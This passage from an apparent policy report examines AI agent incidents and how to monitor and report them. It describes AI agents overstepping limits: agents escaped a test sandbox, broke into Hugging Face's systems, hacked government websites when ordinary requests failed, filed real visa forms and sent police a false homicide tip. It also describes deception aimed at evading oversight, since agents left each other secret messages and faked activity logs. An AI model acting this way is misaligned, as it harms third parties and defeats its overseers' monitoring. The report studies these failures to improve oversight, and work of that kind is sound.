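| Signals | "We watch for unusual activity" | An alert follows every attempt by an agent to reach an unapproved address |
| Coverage | "We monitor our models" | Monitors check all consumer chats and 80% of business traffic, with a list of what they leave out |
| Time to detection | "We detect problems promptly" | Staff learn of 95% of test breaches within an hour |
| Log retention | "We keep appropriate records" | The developer keeps agents' actions for 180 days |
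| Miss rate | "Our monitors are effective" | The developer stages 300 test breaches every quarter and reports how many its monitors missed |

Average detection times can mislead, because a developer can calculate them only for incidents it knows about, so better monitoring can worsen its published figure. Suppose ten incidents occur, and the developer detects eight of them after two hours each but never notices the other two. Its average detection time is two hours. If it then improves its monitoring and finds the remaining two after 60 days, the average rises to about 290 hours, or twelve days.

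Miss rates raise the same difficulty, since nobody can count unknown incidents. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who note that the correct answers needed to judge a system in use often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never become available. Staged breaches partly solve this. The developer could have a scripted agent contact a harmless outside address that the developer owns, without warning the staff who handle alerts. The developer would then know exactly how many staged breaches occurred and when each began.

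If the monitors miss none of 300 staged breaches, the true miss rate for breaches of that kind is probably below 1%. A monitor that missed 1% would have a 5% chance of catching all 300, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If the monitors miss 15, the true rate probably lies between 3% and 8%. These estimates hold only for breaches similar to the staged ones, and a capable agent may find a route that nobody thought to stage.

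A standard also has to set log retention and detection time together. A developer that often learns of problems from outside complaints should base its retention period on how long those complaints take to arrive.

The October practices partly meet these tests. An auditor can check whether all of an agent's network traffic goes through a monitored gateway, but would find it harder to check whether a developer has used single-use machines "where possible" or followed "good engineering practices". Severity scoring is a bigger problem. The agencies expect each developer to set up its own scoring, say that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, and leave severity scores to future work. Until a common scale exists, a developer can avoid some of the practices by rating its incidents as minor.

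Measure 3.5 lists methods but sets no numbers for them. Sidhu and colleagues name the right quantities but let each company choose the values. This is still useful because an auditor could compare a company's results with its own written targets, and customers could compare companies' targets if they were public.

More precision also has drawbacks. Rao and colleagues report that participants worried about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A developer that has to report its detection rate for forbidden connections may neglect harms that nobody measures. A public list of signals would also help attackers avoid them. Developers could reduce that risk by showing the exact signals to auditors in confidence and publishing only the coverage and miss rates.

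### For and against keeping the standards voluntary

One argument for voluntary standards is that they can be produced faster than laws. The US agencies published their practices within months of the summer's escapes, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. But voluntary work can also be slow. Rao and colleagues held their workshops in spring 2025 and published in March 2026, and NIST still has not published the revision of its incident guide more than a year after the AI Action Plan.

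A stronger argument is that developers know how their models fail and which monitors work, and they may speak more freely about weaknesses when the result will be advice instead of a legal duty. Guidance is also easier to update than law, because the US agencies can revise it without waiting for a legislature. Rao and colleagues quote a paper's prediction that standards written today are unlikely to suffice in a year, and the agencies likewise expect new technical solutions to change how developers carry out the practices.

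Voluntary standards can also gain some force without becoming law. A bank could write the October practices into its contract with an AI supplier, and an insurer could ask about them before it offers cover. This works best for harms that the bank or insurer would have to pay for. It does little for a third party whose server an agent enters during a test, because that party has no contract with anyone involved.

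The main objection to voluntary standards is that a developer faces no penalty for ignoring them. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that AI companies have too few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people. One asked how anybody could trust companies to check their own compliance when there were so many failures. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) argues that OpenAI's accidental intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face exposed deep flaws in both the security practices and the regulation of leading AI companies.

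Adoption is uneven even where the law gives companies a reason to take part. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The US practices are not backed by a comparable legal duty, so a developer loses less by ignoring them.

The agencies could fix the vague wording while keeping the standards voluntary. They could publish a common severity scale and a method for staging test breaches, and ask developers to report the results in the same format. Getting developers to participate is harder. Those whose monitoring misses many breaches have the most to lose from publishing their results, so the companies that volunteer are likely to be those whose monitoring is already good.

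## What the incidents of 2026 showed about self-monitoring

In the second half of 2026, several organisations published accounts of AI agents that had acted on other people's computer systems during tests. Many of the accounts include dates, so they give a rough check on how well companies monitor themselves.

The dates show three delays. The first runs from the event until the organisation running the agents detects it, the second from detection until the organisation notifies the people affected, and the third from notification until it publishes an account of the incident. Better monitors shorten the first delay, but the other two depend mostly on how quickly people make decisions.

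### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. Both ran as agents in a closed test environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. On 8 July agents reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the test, and they broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

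Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company reported that its own AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion earlier that week. It had removed the intruder and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

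On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its infrastructure. The activity had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July the two companies shared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI published a notice the next day. OpenAI traced the intrusion only because agents later did something else that set off an alarm. Hugging Face's investigators had found an OpenAI server's address, so they might have made the connection themselves, but perhaps not as soon.

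In the notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention that staff had seen earlier signs of trouble, which became public with the technical report on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same kind of security test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got out by another route the next day.

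OpenAI's monitors thus raised at least two useful alerts before the break-in, but the company did not understand them. OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying that the company "missed and failed to act on" these signals.

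OpenAI also reports that the safeguards on its released products, which it had deliberately left off for the test, would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The test was a good reason to switch off safeguards that block the model, because blocking would have spoiled the measurement, but it was a weaker reason to go without a monitor that only alerts staff.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reviewed the agents' behaviour independently. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 (METR, 2026). The review covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why staff did not act on the warnings.

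In a quotation that OpenAI included in its notice, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was grateful for the collaboration but added that no company working in secret would solve AI safety. In its own disclosure, written before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face complained that commercial providers' safeguards had blocked its staff from analysing the attack with leading models, because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff had to use an open-weight model instead.

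### Anthropic's searches of old records

Anthropic found its cases by searching the records of completed tests. It began the search on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. CyberScoop reported that two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

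This first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a run, but it missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth intrusion from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four intrusions and no others of similar or greater severity.

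All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Nobody appears to have checked whether the connection was open, although checking would have been much easier than searching millions of transcripts afterwards.

On 9 October Anthropic published more cases from its evaluations and internal use that it considered much less serious. Claude had worked around restrictions on data, exploited a basic software flaw on a server and submitted forms on real websites. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

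On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. During a test, it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the homicide. In the tip, the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the test instructions, which prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data but did not mention submitting forms.

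Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in October. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, gives the delay as both 81 days and nine days. These counts fit a notification on about 7 October, 81 days after the tip and nine days after Anthropic discovered it on about 28 September.

Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that other agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's live site after the practice versions failed to load. They filed one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Either nobody noticed the first application for three months, or somebody noticed it and did not prevent the rest.

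Anthropic says that the October cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. The White House has since demanded immediate disclosure from AI companies. The police said they had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation. The State Department had not processed any of the applications when the mistake was discovered.

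The impact does seem to have been small, mainly because the police filtered out the tip themselves. Anthropic's monitoring contributed little. If the police hadn't filtered it out, detectives could have spent over two months pursuing the tip before anyone told them it was false. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the department's reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

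In a letter of 10 August, members of Congress criticised Anthropic over the intrusions it disclosed in July and warned of serious implications for national security if the company had failed to detect the breaches for months (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They also asked when each test began and when Anthropic learned of each incident. In a follow-up letter from the same office, they asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed anything unusual before 23 July, because Anthropic's reply had not addressed this. The lawmakers also wanted to know whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The answer matters because Anthropic needed to start keeping and reading the logs if nobody did, but needed better alerts or training if someone had read them and seen nothing wrong.

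### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In the third case, an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, was running the agents. During an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, in which agents also impersonated staff. The agents did not access any private data.

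Both organisations published accounts, so an outsider can compare what the evaluator and the website's owner each say happened. That makes the case easier to check than Anthropic's October report. The harm was slight, but the timing is discouraging. By October, professional agent testers had read about months of similar failures, and these still happened.

An evaluator whose agents misbehave on a website holds the logs, but if it is testing another company's model, that company may need the information too. The website's owner may see a burst of strange traffic without knowing which evaluator or model it came from. Unless the companies' contracts specify who will tell the owner, each company might assume that another will.

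Government evaluators have had the same kind of failure. While the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, agents took malicious actions on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. AISI notified GitHub before publishing, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. The incident is evidence against assuming that moving tests from companies to governments would make them safe.

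### Where the time went

In the table below, detection means detection by the organisation that ran the agents. Some ranges are wide because the accounts give only the month. Where the dates are not enough to work out each delay separately, the table gives only the total.

| Event | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days | 1 day | 1 day | 10 days |
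| Claude enters real systems, earliest of three cases, April | 12 to 16 weeks | A week or less | 3 days or less | 3 to 4 months |
| Claude enters a fourth organisation's systems, January | 6 to 8 months | – | – | 7 to 8 months |
| Claude sends the false tip, 18 July | About 72 days | About 9 days | About 2 days | 83 days |
| Claude files visa applications, May and August | – | – | – | 4 to 5 months for the first, 6 to 10 weeks for the rest |
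| Trajectory Labs' agents probe Epoch AI's site, October | – | – | – | Under 10 weeks |

Detection accounted for most of the delay in every case where detection and notification times can be separated. If Anthropic had called the police on the day it found the tip, the police would have waited about 72 days instead of 81. A deadline for notification after discovery would therefore have made little difference here. Quick notification matters more when the victim can still limit the harm.

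The eight-day figure for OpenAI understates how long the company took to respond, because it covers only the time from the break-in to the alert that led staff to it. The test continued for more than three weeks after that alert on 27 June, apart from a short pause in early July, before OpenAI disabled it. During that time the company had detected a problem but had not recognised it as an incident. A standard that measures only how quickly a monitor raises an alert would not capture this failure.

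OpenAI was quick to publish only its first notice, which came a day after it told Hugging Face. The fuller account, which included the missed warnings, took another 36 days. An early notice helps other organisations protect themselves, and a later report gives investigators time to get the facts right, so a single publication date is not enough to judge how quickly a developer disclosed an incident.

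When one company is slow to publish an incident, others can also take longer to detect their own. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's notice and found intrusions up to three months old. It found the fourth intrusion only because METR needed transcripts. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that agents were reaching the internet against the rules, Anthropic might have checked its own tests sooner. That possibility is a stronger argument for sharing information about near misses than the direct harm in any of these cases.

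### What outsiders found first

Besides Hugging Face, several outsiders discovered activity by OpenAI's agents that the company had not disclosed. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own. Volunteers soon found more sites, as described in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

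Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki "many months before" and failed to disclose it. The activity began only in late May, so OpenAI could have known for at most about three and a half months.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traced agents through the public records of a service that scans web addresses. Much of this work came from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The researchers found agents active from at least 6 March, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In May and June the agents tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government health website. The agents were looking up statistics, a task unrelated to security, and turned to hacking when ordinary requests failed.

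The same records show that the agents' use of the scanning service collapsed on the day activity on the wiki did. Someone at OpenAI may have noticed and stopped them, or a training run may have ended.

The researchers saw no sign that the attempts had succeeded, but warned that their records were incomplete. On 23 September, the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that an agent had reached non-public government information. Cable and colleagues think this was probably the same incident. If so, the public records had shown only the less serious part of it.

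A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described failed attempts on a US Education Department site and on Canada's national archive. In the American case, agents sent more than 200,000 requests on 17 June, and Transluce informed the department 100 days later, on 25 September (Bot Mutiny, *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say*, 2026). Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics were consistent with those of the company's agents.

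Outsiders were not always quicker than developers. They had no access to the developer's logs and depended on traces that agents happened to leave in public. Hugging Face was fast because its own systems were under attack and it had good monitoring. Many victims lack such monitoring. Two organisations, for example, learned of intrusions into their systems only when Anthropic told them. An outsider that does find the activity usually still needs the developer to confirm where it came from.

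### How far the evidence goes

These cases are few, and people know about them only because an organisation searched its records and published the results, or because an outsider exposed them. ComplexDiscovery lists disclosures about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI in less than three weeks. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to disclose and would look safer than Anthropic, which searched 481 million transcripts and reported even minor cases.

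Dividing the four intrusions by the 481 million transcripts would not give a meaningful rate, because most of those runs may have had no internet access and so no opportunity to enter anyone's systems. The search may also have missed some intrusions. Claude did the second stage of the review, and a model reviewing its own transcripts may overlook the same things it got wrong the first time.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running record of such cases, calls the July break-in the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models. More severe activity could have gone unidentified. OpenAI writes that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later saw it as one result of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. A search for break-ins might miss other results, such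 as an agent filling in a form it should have left alone.

Most of the cases arose in testing or internal use, so they are weak evidence about how well developers monitor their released products. Testing makes monitoring look worse than it is in some respects, because developers had switched off safeguards that their customers' traffic passes through. But monitoring should also have been easier in testing, because the developers or their partners ran the tests and could read the transcripts without intruding on customers' privacy. Anthropic still took about ten weeks to find the false tip in records it was free to read, which gives some reason to doubt that it would find similar actions faster in business traffic that it may not keep.

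The setting also matters for regulation, because a rule tied to a model's release may not cover tests, and each law sets its own threshold for reporting.

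## Which events count as reportable incidents

A reporting threshold is the test for whether a company must report an event to the authorities. In the United States, the breakouts of 2026 mostly fell below it. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the definitions in state law. These and other definitions now in use around the world differ on whether anyone must already have been harmed, how bad the harm must be, and whether tests and in-house use count.

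### What each definition requires

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts cases from anyone, has the broadest definition. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Nobody has to prove that any harm occurred. This loose definition suits an archive, which imposes no duties on anyone.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only harm that has happened. An AI system's development, use or malfunction must have directly or indirectly harmed someone's health, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated human rights or laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or harmed property, communities or the environment. There is no minimum severity. Tests that hurt someone also count, because the definition covers development.

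The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list but sets the bar higher for most items. Harm to health, property or the environment has to be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. Breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights don't have to be serious to count. If the recruitment tool that rejected the returning bookkeeper broke EU discrimination law, that could be a serious incident even though nobody was injured.

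The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also finds the Act's test of seriousness vague compared with the OECD's work.

California's frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

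- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

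A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

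In SB 53's list of reportable incidents, only the item on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the law would not require a report until somebody was hurt.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's definition almost word for word. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition as California's. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

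In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's significant, uninstructed breach of its operator's limits as a "control incident", even if the limits are only implicit and the breach causes no harm. They also define a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The practices are voluntary, so neither term creates a duty to report.

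| Definition | Must harm have happened? | How severe? | Do testing and internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | No minimum | Not excluded |
| OECD | Yes | No minimum | Yes for development; internal use not excluded |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Serious, except for breaches of fundamental rights law | Not mentioned |
| California SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | Death or bodily injury, or catastrophic scale | Yes, except that the deception item excludes tests designed to provoke it |
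| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Control incident | No | The agent's actions must be "significant" | Yes |
| Control near-miss | No | A foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | Yes |

### The same events under each definition

The next table applies these definitions to three events from 2026 and to a hypothetical case in which a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm. California officials have stated their view of the Hugging Face breach. The other answers are interpretations of the wording, and a regulator or court might disagree with some of them.

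| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act | California and New York | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably | Disputed | No, according to California | Yes |
| Claude files visa applications on a live government site | Possibly, as near harm | No | No | No | Yes, if "significant" |
| Claude sends police a false homicide tip | Probably, as near harm | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes, if "significant" |
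| A chatbot encourages self-harm and the user is badly injured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| The same chatbot, but the user is unhurt | Yes, as near harm | No | No | No | No |

The false tip shows why the words "leads to" matter in the OECD and EU definitions. The police had flagged the tip as spam, so it led to almost nothing. If detectives had believed it and questioned an innocent person, the OECD's definition would probably have covered it, and the EU's might have too. Claude's behaviour would have been the same either way. A test based on harm therefore partly measures how well the victims protected themselves, which is weak evidence of whether the developer has a problem to fix.

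In the chatbot case, a serious injury to one person would be reportable in the EU but not in California. The AI Act covers serious harm to health that an AI system causes, even indirectly. SB 53 covers an injury to one person only if it results from tampering with a model's weights or from "loss of control", which the law does not define. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot that ignores its safety training is out of control, but a bad answer to a user is more naturally described as a malfunction. SB 53's catastrophic risk item would not cover the injury either, because it requires far more victims.

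The definition of a control incident gives almost the opposite results to the EU's. It covers the agents that filed forms and broke into servers, because they went beyond their tasks, even where nobody was harmed. It excludes the chatbot, because an ordinary chatbot only produces replies and is not an agent in the agencies' sense. It also excludes actions prompted by an attacker, so whether an event counts can depend as much on its cause as on its effect.

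Only the AI Incident Database's definition could cover all five cases, and no company is required to report to the database. A government that adopted just one of the other definitions would miss either cases where chatbots hurt people or cases where agents escaped without hurting anyone.

### The Hugging Face breach in California and the EU

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told state lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The San Francisco news site Mission Local later quoted a spokesperson for the office as saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

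That is reasonable for ordinary cybersecurity incidents, such as a criminal stealing an AI company's customer list. But it overlooks the distinction that NIST, NSA and CISA draw between cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, and control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, as at Hugging Face, where it was the attacker.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the item on deception and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the models slipped past SB 53 partly because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

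According to Mission Local's summary of METR's review, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring through deception. The state could still conclude that this did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the law does not specify how to measure such an increase. The officials' reading is defensible, though not the only possible one.

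Governor Newsom's office has said that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires a yearly review of certain definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not of the definition of "critical safety incident." Legislators would therefore have to revisit the reporting threshold on their own initiative. OpenAI has asked them to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

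An event below the reporting threshold can still have legal consequences. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November and that the attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. California's own officials thought the company had not been obliged to report the attack to the state.

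OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. Nobody died or was injured, and critical infrastructure kept running. The agents downloaded private code, but copying leaves the original intact, and permanence is one factor in assessing property damage under the European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Separate Commission guidance on general-purpose models includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

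Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta, who cite their article, say the definition arguably excludes even this breach. On either view, whether an escape is reportable depends on where the agent goes next. If it breaks into another company's servers, the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches applies. If it escapes from the same test but only posts messages on a public website, it may cause none of the listed harms, even though the developer's containment failed in the same way.

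In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compared the event with the Act's list and found no item that clearly fitted. He suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have been awkward for OpenAI, which had recently admitted that it needed to disclose more. Another company might not feel the same pressure to report.

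### Whether to include near misses

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning first among the purposes of serious incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a similar aim for SB 53, which is to produce more evidence about AI risks for future policy. A threshold that mostly requires death, injury or serious damage to have occurred does not fit easily with either purpose.

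GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The breaches that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May and early July support the proposal. They were at most near misses under a law that counts only harm to others, though arguably already control incidents under the US agencies' definition, because the AI agents had breached their limits. A duty to report either kind of event could have alerted the authorities before the break-in at Hugging Face.

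Near misses also provide more data. Suppose a developer records 200 near misses and four harmful events in a year, then improves its test environment and records 100 near misses and two harmful events the next year. The fall in harmful events is weak evidence that the change helped, because chance alone would produce two or fewer about 24% of the time if the true rate were still four a year. Chance would almost never reduce near misses from 200 to 100. But that drop indicates a lower risk of harmful events only if near misses have the same causes and staff report them as diligently as before. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

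The main objection is the burden. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey, 2026) mentions an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour at frontier labs. If companies sent a regulator 30,000 reports a year and each took an hour to read, the reading alone would occupy about 18 full-time officials. Most would probably be trivial, and a serious report could go unnoticed among them, much as OpenAI's staff failed to recognise the importance of their own alerts.

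It is also unclear whether an event counts as a near miss when a control works as intended, such as when a gateway stops an agent from contacting an unapproved address. The agencies' phrase "reasonably foreseeable" leaves this to each company's judgement. A cautious company might report every blocked attempt and a less cautious one might report none, so their totals would not be comparable.

One compromise is to make only some reports compulsory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk has materialised and how reporting is enforced as separate design choices. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter of a federal database who would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats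 involving weapons materials, but make reporting near misses voluntary. This would keep the number of compulsory reports low, but it would not have required OpenAI to disclose its warnings from May.

Hennis notes that near misses appear three times in the EU's Code of Practice but not in the AI Act. Companies that signed the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks. If a near miss suggests that a risk is no longer acceptable, they may have to reassess their safety framework or update a model report. The AI Office may then learn about the near miss indirectly, but only after the company has decided that it matters.

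A threshold based on specific failures of control would avoid much of the noise. Companies could file a report each time an agent reaches the open internet against the rules, takes administrator control of a machine or enters somebody else's system, and send only periodic totals of the attempts their controls blocked. These events are easier to recognise than a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and under this threshold OpenAI would have had to file its first report in late May. The list would need regular updating, and it would not help the chatbot's users, for whom a test based on harm to health works better.

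### One incident or a thousand

Suppose a developer updates a model that a thousand employers use to screen job applicants, and the new version starts to mark down people with career breaks. This could count as one incident because there is one fault to fix, a thousand because each employer's tool failed, or many thousands, one for each applicant who lost an interview. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the open problems in defining them, along with when an incident begins and ends.

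Whether incidents are counted by fault or by failure can reverse a comparison between companies. If one developer has a single fault that affects a thousand employers, and another has ten faults that each affect one employer, the second has ten times as many faults but a hundredth as many failures. Engineers deciding what to repair will find the number of faults more useful, while anyone estimating harm is better served by the number of people affected.

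The definitions only partly settle how to count incidents. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", which allows grouping, and a control incident can involve "one or more" agents. Under that wording, the Hugging Face breach is one incident, even though about 700 agents joined the attack and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The 20 visa applications are harder to count because Claude filed one of them months before the rest. They could be one incident, two or 20.

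In California, whether an event is reportable can also depend on how incidents are counted. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply to a "single incident", which the law does not define. Suppose 600 agents built on one model share a fault and, acting without human oversight, each steal $2 million from a different company, for a total of $1.2 billion. The total passes the threshold if the thefts count as one incident, but if they count as 600, each is far below it and the developer may have nothing to report. The developer would therefore have an obvious reason to count them separately.

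Grouping events by their cause would prevent that, but the cause is often unknown when a report is due. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same break-in separately for days before they realised they were working on the same case. A practical system would open a record for each event, link the records once investigators find a common cause, and keep separate totals for faults, affected deployments and people harmed. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents every year from January 2027. Unless the office explains what it counted as one incident, readers will not be able to tell whether a rise from five incidents to fifty means more faults or one fault that spread.

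## Legal duties to report

When an event passes a law's reporting threshold, the company responsible has to notify a particular authority by a deadline. The European Union and California already impose such duties on developers of the most capable models, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

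The deadlines below for Article 73 of the EU's AI Act come from Sidhu and colleagues, those for the EU's Code of Practice come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), and those for the American states come from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
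| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national market surveillance authority | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Set by national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
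| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois AI Safety Act | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

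All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to the police or another public safety agency.

### High-risk systems in the EU

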